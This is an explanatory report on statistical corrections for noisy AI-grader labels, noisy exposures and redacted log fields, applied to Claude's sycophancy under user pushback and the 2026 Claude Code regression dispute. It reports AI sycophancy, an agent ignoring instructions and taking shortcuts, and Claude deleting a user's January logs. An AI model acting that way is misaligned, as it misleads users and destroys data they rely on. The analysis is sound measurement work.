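The first average is precise because it uses every conversation, but the grader's errors bias it. The second estimates that bias from the few conversations with both kinds of label. The method doesn't require estimates of the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and because it corrects each group separately, the grader's error rates can differ between groups. If reviewers had found 16 sycophantic conversations in both groups, the method would have given 5.3% for both, correctly showing no effect.

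Economists often use a regression instead of comparing two rates, so that they can include other variables such as topic. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe a regression version of the correction. The analyst first regresses the grader's label on pushback, which gives a slope of 9 points in the example. In the validation sample, the analyst then regresses the grader's error (its label minus the human label) on pushback, which gives a slope of 0.7 − 3.7 = −3 points. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives the corrected difference, 9 − (−3) = 12 points.

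The bias in the first slope equals the slope of the errors. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a distorted result, since even a few errors can distort it if they cluster where users push back.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress whose policy topics trained people had already labelled. They drew 5,000 bills at a time, had language models label all of them, and used the human labels for only 250. Over 1,000 repetitions, most of the uncorrected regressions were substantially biased. The corrected ones were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

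#### How precise the correction is

More automated grading can't make up for a small validation sample. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ q(1−q)/n + (1−p)² × specificity × (1−specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1−sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

where n is the number of conversations the grader labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and sycophantic conversations in the validation sample. Only the first term shrinks as the grader labels more conversations.

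In the pushback example, the grader labelled about 6,000 conversations with pushback and 32,000 without, and reviewers labelled 600 in all. The margins of error on the 12-point difference would be roughly:

| Method | 95% margin | Needs equal error rates in both groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.0 points | No |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points | No |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±5.4 points | No |
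| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | ±2.1 points | Yes |

The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates does slightly worse here than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues found much the same on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

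Using the same error rates for both groups more than halves the margin of error, but it assumes that the grader is equally accurate with and without pushback, which is the point in question. The same 600 labels can test that assumption. If differences in the error rates had produced the whole gap, the grader would wrongly flag about 41 of the 284 harmless conversations with pushback in the validation sample, and about 14 of the 284 without. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

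A second language model is not a good replacement for the human reviewers. Dell and Rambachan point out that biases are often correlated across models, so two graders may agree because they make the same mistake. Human labels are imperfect too, but Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth and assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Reviewers may well disagree about whether a supportive reply was sycophantic, so the company has to define sycophancy before any of these corrections is much use.

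### Which conversations people get to check

To protect privacy, Anthropic had people check only a small subset of the grader's results, drawn from conversations that users had agreed to let the company review. Users on claude.ai share a conversation with Anthropic when they press its thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Checking these conversations is a sensible way to improve a grader's instructions, but users who press a button may not have typical conversations.

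Dell and Rambachan treat this as a missing-data problem, since most conversations have no human label. Their correction requires those labels to be missing at random. Randomly choosing which conversations to label guarantees this, and a weighted sample like Pinterest's also works, but neither applies when users choose which conversations to share.

How much this biases the estimates depends on the method. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 everywhere, but 40% of the shared conversations are sycophantic because people often share a chat to complain about it. Reviewers would find 40% of this sample sycophantic, and the grader would flag 35%. Prediction-powered inference would therefore add 5 points to the grader's rate for each group, giving 23% with pushback and 14% without, when the true rates are 17.3% and 5.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still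 give the true rates, because it uses the validation sample only to estimate the grader's error rates, which are the same everywhere.

Lee and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation. They held the true rate in the data of interest at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the estimator used in prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed.

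The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails if the grader's error rates on shared conversations differ from those on ordinary traffic. For example, users might mostly share clear-cut cases, where the grader's specificity is 0.99, compared with 0.95 on ordinary traffic. The company would then calculate sycophancy rates of 21.5% with pushback and 10.1% without, and conclude that pushback roughly doubles sycophancy when the true ratio is 3.25. If specificity on ordinary traffic also fell when users pushed back, the company might not be able to detect this from the shared conversations.

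Published agreement rates don't answer the question either. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that people and Claude agreed on 84.3% to 93.9% of labels in a check of 100 conversations that users opted to share. That study used different questions, and its "pushback" label meant Claude pushing back against the user. Agreement rates can also hide high error rates when the outcome is uncommon. If 9% of conversations are sycophantic, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 91% of the time.

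A better validation sample would be a random draw from each group, read by a few approved reviewers under strict controls. If that isn't possible, the company could ask a random sample of users for permission. Some would refuse, but the company would know how many, and could compare their recorded topics and grader labels with those of the users who agreed.

### Other explanations for the gap

Suppose a good validation sample confirmed that sycophancy is more common in conversations with pushback. Something else could still produce both.

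Topic is the obvious alternative explanation, since relationship conversations had more pushback and more sycophancy. The published figures allow a rough check. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, so the rate for other topics must have been about 7% to give 9% overall. If pushback had no effect within either group, the difference in topic mix alone would produce sycophancy rates of about 9.7% with pushback and 8.9% without. That accounts for less than 1 point of the 9-point gap.

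So the split between relationships and everything else explains little of the gap. Differences within a domain could explain more. Someone going through a bitter divorce may argue with Claude more than someone wondering what to say on a first date, and may also get more one-sided sympathy.

Conversation length is a less obvious candidate. A user can push back only after Claude has answered, so conversations with pushback contain at least two user messages and are probably longer on average. If every reply had an independent 3% chance of being sycophantic, about 9% of three-reply conversations would contain a sycophantic reply, compared with 17% to 19% of those with six or seven replies. The rate could therefore double even if pushback had no effect.

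Sycophancy may also cause pushback, rather than the other way around. A user who gets a gushing first answer may object to the flattery, and a label for the whole conversation would record both the sycophancy and the pushback but not which came first. Grading only the replies after the first objection would ensure that the pushback came before the graded replies. It would not make the groups comparable, because whatever made the first answer poor could make the later ones poor too.

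An analyst could adjust for topic and the quality of the first answer. Adjusting for conversation length is riskier, because pushback makes conversations longer and some of its effect may come through the extra replies. The pushback labels may also contain errors, which distort results differently from errors in the sycophancy labels.

### Replaying the same conversation

An experiment could remove most of these explanations at once. Anthropic would need the stored text, but an automated system could process it without anyone reading it. The steps would be:

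1. Draw a random sample of guidance conversations and cut each one off after Claude's first answer.
2. Make two copies. In one, the next user message is an objection that adds no new facts. In the other, it is a neutral follow-up of similar length.
3. Have the same version of Claude, with the same settings, answer both copies several times.
4. Grade only the new replies, and have people label a random subset from each arm.

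Both copies have the same topic, user and first answer, so these can't explain a difference between the new replies. The neutral message keeps the number of turns equal. The objection adds no new facts, because Claude should change its advice when it learns something relevant. Anthropic found that some users push back by supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and a third copy could test the effect of that separately.

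People still have to check labels in each arm, because the experiment doesn't prevent differential misclassification. A grader that labels every concession as sycophantic will mislabel justified concessions in the objection arm, but will rarely make that error in the neutral one.

The experiment would require few resources. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 220 conversations per arm to detect a difference between 18% and 9%, and about 3,500 to detect one between 11% and 9%. Using the same conversations in both arms would usually reduce these numbers.

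The result would be the average effect of a scripted objection on Claude's next reply. Real users choose when to object, and may object mostly in conversations where Claude is especially likely to give in. To estimate the effect in conversations where users did push back, researchers could replace the objection with a neutral message. Both methods would measure the effect on only one reply. Studying a longer argument would require a simulated user, who might not react as real people do.

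### What Anthropic's own replay test measured

Anthropic did run a replay, but to compare model versions. After seeing the results on pushback, the company trained two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on synthetic relationship conversations built around the ways people push back. It then took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave the newer models part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as their own, and a grader assessed what they wrote next. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

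Both newer models were less sycophantic, in relationship guidance and across all guidance topics. In relationship guidance, the rate for Opus 4.7 was half that of Opus 4.6. This test gives better evidence about model versions than comparing ordinary logs from two periods, because the users and their problems were the same for each version. It doesn't show that pushback causes sycophancy, because it had no matching copies of the conversations without the pushback.

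The choice of conversations could also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose an old and a new model are each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but their failures are unrelated. If the test included only conversations where the old model failed, the new one would fail in just 10% of them and look far better, despite being no better overall. Anthropic's test used conversations from "prior generations" of Claude, so the size of this effect depends on how many came from the version used for comparison. A fair estimate of the change in everyday use would need a random sample of conversations, including ones the older models handled well.

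The grader could also be biased toward one version. Anthropic trained the newer models using grades from another copy of Claude. If those models learned to write replies that a Claude grader rates highly, a similar grader might miss more of their sycophancy than it missed in older models. Separate validation samples for each version would reveal this.

Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed to the improvement, because many things change between model generations and it has no counterfactual. To measure the contribution, it would have to train a second copy of Opus 4.7 in the same way but without the synthetic relationship conversations, then run the same test on both.

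## Noisy exposures: Google's estimate of what model quality does to use

A grader's mistakes about outcomes can bias a comparison in either direction. Random error in measuring the exposure (the suspected cause) has a more predictable effect. In simple cases, it makes the cause look weaker than it is, so an investigator could wrongly rule it out.

An analyst who knows how large the error is can often correct for it. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a Google paper from August 2026, Tribbia applies the simplest such correction to the kind of data that usage logs contain. Tribbia asks whether a better model makes people use a product more. All of the data are simulated, so Tribbia can check the method against the known answer.

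### Comparing users of the same version

When a company releases a model to everyone at once, use may rise because the model is better, or because of advertising, press coverage or the time of year. Keeping some users on the old model would separate these explanations, but Tribbia says many companies are unwilling to do it. The proposed method instead compares people who use the same version for different tasks:

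1. Score each model version on each category of task, such as coding or creative writing.
2. Calculate what share of each person's use went to each category in an early period, here weeks 1 to 7, and keep those shares fixed from then on.
3. Multiply each share by the score for that category and add up the results. The total is the user's quality exposure.
4. Subtract the average exposure of everyone on the same version.
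5. Regress engagement on what remains, with an indicator for each version and controls for the week, subscription type and earlier engagement.

In the simulated data, the coding score rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. For two illustrative users, one who spends 80% of the time on coding and 20% on writing, and one who does the opposite, the exposures are:

| | Old version | New version |
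|---|---|---|
| Mostly coding | 3.36 | 4.28 |
| Mostly writing | 2.93 | 3.90 |
| Average of the two | 3.15 | 4.09 |
| Coder's exposure minus the average | +0.21 | +0.19 |

The table shows that the method mostly uses initial differences in quality between categories, although Tribbia presents it as a way to exploit uneven improvement. Writing improved more than coding, but the coder still has the higher exposure because the calculation uses the level of quality and coding started out ahead. As Tribbia points out, the differences between users would remain even if every category had improved by the same amount. The method therefore largely compares coders with writers, who may differ in many other ways.

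The version indicators remove anything that affected all users of a version equally, such as an advertising campaign, but they also remove the average gain in quality. To estimate a release's overall effect on use, a company would have to multiply the estimated slope by that average gain, and assume that a one-point difference in quality has the same effect between versions as between users.

Fixing the shares before a release prevents the release from affecting them. If a release improves coding and people respond by coding more, shares measured afterward are partly a result of the release. However, shares from an earlier period are an imprecise measure of what each person does now.

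### Why noise shrinks an estimate

Let X be a user's true exposure and W = X + U the measured one. The error U averages zero and is unrelated to X and to everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose the outcome follows Y = α + βX + e, where e is everything else. In a large sample, a regression of Y on the measured exposure has the slope

cov(W, Y) / var(W) = β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ.

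The error adds nothing to the numerator, because it is unrelated to the outcome, but it enlarges the denominator, so the estimated slope shrinks toward zero. This is called attenuation. The factor λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the measured exposure's variance that comes from the true exposure. If the true exposure has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, then λ is 0.8 and a true slope of 1 appears as 0.8.

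This happens because the users with the highest measured exposure include many whose measurement error happened to be positive. Their true exposure is closer to average than measured, and so their outcomes are closer to average too.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias, because the estimated slope converges to λβ rather than β. Noise in the exposure also makes a real effect harder to detect. For a weak effect, a study with a reliability of 0.8 needs about 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many users as one with no measurement noise. Random noise in a continuous outcome, by contrast, widens the margin of error but leaves the slope unbiased.

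### Dividing by the reliability ratio

If noise multiplies the slope by λ, dividing the estimated slope by λ corrects it. Tribbia built the simulation so that one extra point of quality raises the log-odds of activity by 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The uncorrected estimate was 0.876, with a 95% interval from 0.788 to 0.955, which excludes the true value of 1.0.

To estimate λ, Tribbia correlated users' task shares in the first seven weeks with their shares under each of the two later versions. The average correlation was 0.861. Such a correlation can stand in for λ because two measurements with independent errors of equal size have only the true exposure in common. The corrected estimate is

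0.876 / 0.861 = 1.017,

with an interval from 0.915 to 1.109. Tribbia says that this interval allows for uncertainty in λ. Its endpoints, however, equal the uncorrected ones divided by 0.861, which is what an analyst would get by treating λ as exact. With thousands of users, chance error in the correlation would make little difference. Choosing the wrong kind of reliability could matter more. A λ of 0.80 would have given 1.10 and a λ of 0.90 would have given 0.97, and a company with real data would have no true value to tell it which was better.

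Tribbia ran several other estimators on the same simulated data:

| Estimator | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Within-version, corrected | 102% |
| Within-version, uncorrected | 81% to 88% |
| Difference-in-differences for each user | 78% |
| Separate fixed level for each user | 69% |
| No version controls | 63% |
| Current task shares instead of fixed ones | 62% |

A longer early period recovered more of the effect, because shares based on more weeks contain less noise. Three weeks of data recovered 78.5% of the effect, five weeks 84.9% and seven weeks 86.7%. When Tribbia shuffled the exposures among users of the same version, the effect disappeared, as it should. The method also found no significant effect on the number of prompts, which quality did not affect in the simulation.

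### Where the same correction overshoots

Tribbia also simulated effects on session length and on churn, meaning users who leave, and these cast doubt on the correction.

| Outcome | True effect | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.007 |
| Session length | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.459 |
| Churn | −0.600 | −0.817 | −0.949 |

The active-days figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a different fit of the same model. For session length, the uncorrected estimate was almost exactly right, but the correction moved it so far that the new interval, 0.427 to 0.492, excludes the true value. For churn, the uncorrected estimate was already too large and the correction made it larger, though the interval is wide enough to include the true value.

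Tribbia attributes the session result to Berkson error, in which true values scatter around the measured one. The derivation above assumes classical error, in which measured values scatter around the true one. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of assigning everyone in a group the same value while their true values vary around it. Under Berkson error, X = W + U, with U unrelated to W. The slope of Y on W is then β × var(W) / var(W) = β, so the slope needs no correction in a straight-line model.

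Most of the paper calls the error classical, and the two descriptions conflict. With classical error and a λ of 0.861, the session estimate should have been about 0.344, below its uncorrected interval of 0.367 to 0.424. The simulated error therefore looks more like Berkson error. Tribbia attributes the shortfall in active days to the log-odds model, in which even Berkson error can shrink an estimate. But this shrinkage need not equal the correlation between early and later task shares, so the near-perfect 1.017 may be partly luck.

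Real logs would probably contain both types of error. A few weeks of use are a noisy sample of someone's habits, which is classical error, and those habits then drift, which can act like Berkson error. Both lower the correlation between early and later shares, so dividing by that correlation would tend to overcorrect.

Practitioners can avoid part of this problem by following Tribbia's advice to split the early period into two halves, correlate the shares from each half (call the result ρ), and calculate λ = 2ρ / (1 + ρ). The formula adjusts for each half containing less data than the whole. For example, a correlation of 0.76 between halves gives a λ of 0.86. Because both halves come before the later releases, drift after those releases can't affect the result.

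### From engagement to harmful outputs

Success on simulated data shows that the arithmetic can work when the data follow the rules Tribbia chose, but not that real coders and writers are comparable. Engagement is also a poor guide to harm, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

To study harmful outputs, a company could replace the quality scores with safety test results for each topic and version. Suppose a new version raises the share of sycophantic replies in such a test from 20% to 26% for relationship advice, and from 4% to 5% for coding. Exposure rises by 3.5 percentage points for a user who divides chats equally between the two topics, and by 1 point for a user who only codes. If the new version causes sycophancy in real use, the rate of sycophancy in labelled conversations should increase more for the first user.

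Here the analyst should compare changes in exposure rather than levels. Relationship advice attracts more sycophancy than coding under either version, so an analyst who compared levels would mistake a difference between topics for an effect of the model. Comparing each user before and after the release removes such stable differences, but it works only if the new version changed sycophancy more in some topics than in others.

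For many harms, the analyst could do without user-level exposure. A harmful reply occurs in one conversation, which has its own topic and version, so the analyst doesn't need to predict what the user was doing from earlier habits. The main errors would then be in the topic labels, test scores and harm labels, and the harm labels need the grader corrections already described. User-level exposure is more useful for harms that build up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

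Attenuation is a danger in safety work because it makes a harmful change more likely to look harmless. Many users have only a few chats, so their topic shares are unreliable. If each extra point of exposure truly raises the rate of harm by 0.5 points, and λ is 0.5, the company will measure an increase of only 0.25 points and may fail to detect it.

### Other corrections and what they need

Regression calibration replaces each measured exposure with the best estimate of the true one, given the measurement and the other variables in the analysis. With a λ of 0.8, a user measured at 0.5 points above average counts as 0.4 above. The analyst then runs the regression as usual. For a single noisy exposure, this gives the same answer as dividing by λ (Keogh and White, 2014, *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*).

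The method requires, for a subset of people, either their true exposures or, if the error is classical, a second measurement. With a second measurement, the analyst regresses it on the first, including the same control variables, and uses the slope as the estimate of λ. The correction is exact for linear models and approximate for log-odds models.

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) corrects for measurement error in a study of blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. With one blood pressure reading per woman, a rise of 10 mmHg was associated with a rise of 1.18 units in serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four readings taken half an hour apart showed that a single reading had a reliability of about 0.6. After correction, the estimate rose to 2.04, but its 95% interval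 widened from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, because the correction removes the bias without adding information about the outcome.

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, adds more noise to the exposure to estimate what the regression slope would be with none. The analyst typically adds noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance and repeats the regression about 100 times at each level. The analyst then plots the average slope against the total noise, fits a curve and extends it back to zero noise.

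Suppose the true slope is 1 and λ is 0.8. As the analyst adds noise, the estimated slope falls from 0.80 to 0.73, 0.67, 0.62 and 0.57. A quadratic curve fitted to these points reaches 0.97 at zero total noise, while a straight line reaches only 0.90. If λ is 0.5, the quadratic curve reaches 0.75. SIMEX thus tends to correct too little when measurements are poor. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations, its median bias was −19.0%, compared with 0.8% for regression calibration.

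A second measurement can also serve as an instrumental variable, a variable related to the true exposure but not to the error in the first measurement. With W₁ and W₂ as the two measurements, the estimate is

cov(W₂, Y) / cov(W₂, W₁) = β × var(X) / var(X) = β.

A company could calculate task shares separately for odd and even weeks and use one set as the instrument for the other. The errors in the two sets must be independent of each other and of the outcome, but they need not be the same size.

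| Method | What the analyst needs | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Division by λ | The reliability ratio | Berkson error or a curved relationship |
| Regression calibration | True values for some users, repeated measurements, or the error variance | Error related to the outcome |
| SIMEX | The error variance | A badly chosen curve |
| Instrumental variable | A second measurement | Errors common to both measurements |

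Curved relationships are harder to correct. Classical measurement error makes them look straighter, so it could hide a threshold below which quality makes no difference. Tribbia's model fits a flexible curve, and researchers have not yet settled on the best correction for such models. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a blinded simulation study to compare the options.

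### Noise that a company adds for privacy

Analysts usually have to estimate how noisy a measurement is, but differential privacy is an exception. It limits how much any released result can depend on one person's data, often by adding random noise to counts, and the company that adds the noise knows exactly how it did so. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) calls this "one of the few settings" in which an analyst can know the error distribution precisely.

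The company can also publish the details without weakening the protection, as Gong (2020) stresses in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*. Older techniques, such as swapping values between records, often relied on secrecy, so outsiders could not correct for their effects.

The parameter ε controls the strength of the protection, and smaller values give more privacy. For a count that one person can change by at most 1, a standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with variance 2/ε². In one of Gong's examples, the exposure is a count with variance 10 and ε is 0.25. The noise variance is therefore 32, and the reliability ratio is 10/42, or 0.24. A true slope of 4 would appear as about 0.95 in a large sample, and an analyst who knew ε could correct it without a second measurement.

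Facebook released a dataset on shared web links, with more than 40 trillion cell values and noise added to protect privacy. Facebook warns users about the noise in its *URL Shares FAQ*: "pretending it won't matter is a mistake." Evans and King adapted errors-in-variables methods to this dataset in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. Their regressions are valid despite the noise, but have larger standard errors than the original data would give.

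For curved models, the analyst needs the shape of the noise as well as its variance. In *Tweedie Calculus*, Torres (2026) tested a correction on US Census housing counts in 62 counties, with simulated outcomes and repeated draws of privacy noise. The true slope was 0.20, and the correction cut the median absolute bias from 0.0379 to 0.0001, although the estimates varied more from draw to draw in every county. In another test, Torres found that assuming ordinary Gaussian noise with the same variance as the discrete noise actually used could substantially distort the results.

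Real privacy systems can also introduce errors other than simple noise. Google's Recorder app transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model sorts some users' transcripts by topic inside protected hardware. Google's analysts see only noisy totals for each topic.

Before adding noise, the system caps how much each upload can contribute, because the amount of noise needed depends on the largest possible contribution. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, warn that a cap set too low biases the totals. By default, the system aims to set the cap at the 83rd percentile, so it may reduce contributions from up to about one upload in six. An analyst can't work out from ε how much the cap removed. Tribbia's method also needs task shares for each user, which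 data like Recorder's don't provide, so an analyst would have to compare larger groups, such as regions.

### When the correction makes things worse

A cap is an example of error that depends on the true value. Suppose a logging system compresses differences between users, so that W = 0.5X + U, with a variance of 1 for X and 0.05 for U. The uncorrected slope is then 0.5 / 0.30, or 1.67 times the true slope. Two such measurements would correlate at 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, which suggests good reliability. Dividing the uncorrected slope by 0.83 raises it to twice the true value. Keogh and White note that repeated measurements alone can't reveal this compression. They recommend trying a range of plausible values to see how much the answer changes.

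Error in the exposure may also be related to the outcome. If one model labels both the topic and the harmfulness of each chat, it may treat distress as a sign of both relationship trouble and a harmful reply. These shared errors can produce a nonzero slope even when the true effect is zero, and dividing by λ makes this false effect larger. Keogh and White describe imputation methods that allow the error to depend on the outcome, but these methods require extra information about that dependence.

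When several variables are noisy, the bias can go in any direction, and the variable that needs correcting may be a control. Suppose a user's general enthusiasm for AI affects engagement, and the exposure doesn't but has a correlation of 0.5 with enthusiasm. If every true variable is scaled to a variance of 1 and enthusiasm has an effect of 1, leaving enthusiasm out gives the exposure a false slope of 0.50. Controlling for a measure of enthusiasm with a reliability of 0.5 reduces that slope only to 0.29. Tribbia's control for earlier engagement could have the same weakness if a few weeks of activity are a poor measure of a user's usual level.

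None of these methods removes ordinary confounding. Tribbia acknowledges that software engineers' use might grow faster than creative writers' for reasons unrelated to quality. Fixing task shares in advance doesn't prevent this, because shares measured before the release still separate engineers from writers. If such a trend produced a slope of 0.30 with no true effect, dividing by 0.861 would increase it to 0.35.

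A useful check is whether the next version's quality scores are associated with engagement before that version comes out. They can't affect engagement yet, so an association would point to some other difference between users. When Tribbia ran this check on the simulated data, it found a strong association, but the exposures based on current and future scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the check could hardly distinguish them. The check would be more informative after a release that improved quality on some tasks and reduced it on others.

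## Redacted fields: explaining the decline of Claude Code in 2026

Unlike noise, redaction removes a measurement completely, so the analyst has to estimate the hidden value from a proxy, a related field that is still in the log. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried this in spring 2026. They believed that the agent had become worse and suspected that it was reasoning less before it acted. They could not check directly because the text of its reasoning had disappeared from their logs at about the same time.

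Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that many developers found the agent ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work. The most detailed evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an executive at the chipmaker AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*), who posted an analysis as issue 42796 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The engineer Ben Vanik published a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, analysed Vanik's own logs and wrote the text.

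### The case against redaction

The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four programming projects between January 30 and April 1, 2026. The files contain 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The text is missing from 10,725 of those blocks. Redaction affected 1.5% of blocks on March 5, 25% on March 7, 58% on March 8 and all of them from March 12.

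Over the same two months, the agent began to edit files after reading much less code:

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Laurenzo and Vanik argue that the agent had less room to reason, so it skipped the research and took the easiest fix. They also say the rollout of redaction "correlates precisely" with the decline, and point out that a user reported the problem on March 8, the day redaction passed 50%.

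That match is weaker than it sounds. Redaction went from almost none to complete in a week, so a complaint on nearly any day that week would have been close to some milestone.

### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Each reasoning block carries a signature, a long string of characters that stays in the log even when the text is redacted. Anthropic's developer documentation describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Users can't read it, but longer reasoning produces a longer string. In the 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the two lengths correlated at 0.971. Vanik's figures imply a fixed conversion of about 2.65 signature characters per character of visible text.

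Let R be the length of the reasoning text, S the length of the signature, and D equal 1 if the text is hidden and 0 if it is visible. The analyst learns the average of R for each value of S from visible blocks, and applies it to hidden ones. The estimates are right on average only if

E[R | S, D=1] = E[R | S, D=0].

A signature of a given length must therefore correspond to the same amount of text whether or not that text is hidden. This requirement is a version of the missing-at-random condition, with the signature as the recorded information.

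The correlation of 0.971 between signature length and reasoning length comes entirely from visible blocks, so it can't establish that estimates for hidden blocks are accurate. Suppose Anthropic had switched to a more compact signature format on the day it began hiding text, making every signature 30% shorter for the same reasoning. The correlation among the earlier blocks would be unchanged, but every estimate for a hidden block would be 30% too low. Random scatter matters much less. A correlation of 0.971 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.94, so attenuation would shrink a regression slope by only about 6%.

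The way the signature is made supports using its length as a proxy more strongly than the correlation does. Anthropic's guide to extended thinking says that the visible text was always a summary written by a different model, and that the signature holds the full reasoning even when the summary is omitted. Amazon Web Services' *Thinking encryption* describes the signature the same way. If Claude Code's redaction worked like this, the proxy should also work for hidden blocks. Signature length may even be a better measure than the length of the visible text, since a change in the summarising model could shorten the text without any change in the reasoning. An analyst could then skip the conversion and compare signature lengths directly.

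The conversion is less reliable for other models or later months. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening Claude Code logs in June and finding a 600-character signature and no text. Vanik's ratio would imply a summary of about 230 characters, but nobody had calibrated the ratio on the models in use by then.

Data from the week of the rollout allowed a direct test that Laurenzo and Vanik don't report, which is to compare the signature lengths of visible and hidden blocks from the same day and the same projects. On March 8, 42% of blocks were visible and 58% were hidden. Similar lengths would support both the proxy and the view that redaction didn't change the reasoning. A clear difference would mean that one of these was wrong, or that redaction had reached different kinds of session first.

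### Reasoning shrank before it was hidden

The estimates themselves count against redaction as the cause:

| Period | Estimated median length of a reasoning block | Text visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 30 – Feb 8 | 2,200 characters | Yes |
| Late February | 720 | Yes |
| Mar 1 – 5 | 560 | Almost all |
| From Mar 12 | 600 | No |

The median had fallen by 67% before Anthropic hid any of the text, so this part of the finding doesn't need a proxy. When Anthropic hid the text, the estimate rose slightly.

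The agent's reads per edit also fell early, from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 a week later, when every block was still visible. The figure was 2.5 in the week of March 2 and 2.2 the week after. More than four-fifths of the total fall, from 6.6 to 2.0, had happened by the middle period, which ended on March 7.

Laurenzo and Vanik acknowledge that the decline began before the redaction, which they say then hid it from users. This is more plausible than the claim of a precise correlation, but it does not explain what happened in February or establish whether the agent was reasoning less.

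The median block length doesn't settle that second question. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 4 models can reason between tool calls as well as before them. If an agent that used to write one block of 2,200 characters now writes three of about 730, the median falls by 67% but the total stays the same. The median can also understate a decline in reasoning, because a turn with no reasoning leaves no block to count. The logs contain about one block for every 13 tool calls. Total signature length per completed task would be a better measure.

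Vanik's copy also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, but the evidence depends on two hours with little data. Before redaction, the longest hourly median signature length was 2.6 times the shortest. Afterward, it was 8.8 times the shortest. The hour with the longest median after redaction, 1 a.m., contained only 13 blocks, and the hour with the next longest contained 50. Without those two hours, the ratio after redaction is also 2.6.

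### What else had changed in the logs

Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, which held most of the work from the time Vanik considered normal, so the baseline starts on January 30. The week beginning January 26 has at most three days of data and shows 21.8 reads per edit, against 6.3 the next week. This drop is larger than any that followed, and it happened during the period that the analysis labels good. Without the deleted logs, nobody can tell how much the ratio normally varied from week to week.

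The baseline is also small. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and 14,900 from March 8 to 23, or roughly eleven times as many per day. In early March, Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Vanik wrote about as many prompts in March (5,701) as in February (5,608), so each session probably got less guidance. The work may also have shifted from understanding old code to writing new code, which takes less reading, so reads per edit could fall with no change in the agent.

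Vanik's copy treats part of the growth in activity as waste, because failed attempts lead to more requests. It compares 119,341 requests to the model in March with 1,498 in February. But an agent normally sends at least one request for every prompt, and February had 5,608 prompts. The February request log is presumably incomplete, and if so, the 80-fold increase is weak evidence of waste.

Several of the other measures count events per 1,000 tool calls. Reading a file is a tool call, so when the agent reads less, the denominator shrinks and the rates rise. Dividing by edits instead gives a different picture:

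| Sign of trouble | Per 1,000 tool calls, good period → from Mar 8 | Per 1,000 edits, good period → from Mar 8 |
|---|---|---|
| User interruptions | 0.9 → 5.9 | 13 → 38 |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait" | 8.2 → 21.0 | 115 → 136 |
| The word "simplest" | 2.7 → 4.7 | 38 → 31 |

Per edit, interruptions still triple, but self-corrections rise by only 18%, and the word "simplest" becomes less common. Edits are also an imperfect denominator, because an agent that works by trial and error makes more of them. A rate per finished task would be more convincing than either.

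#### The stop hook's zero

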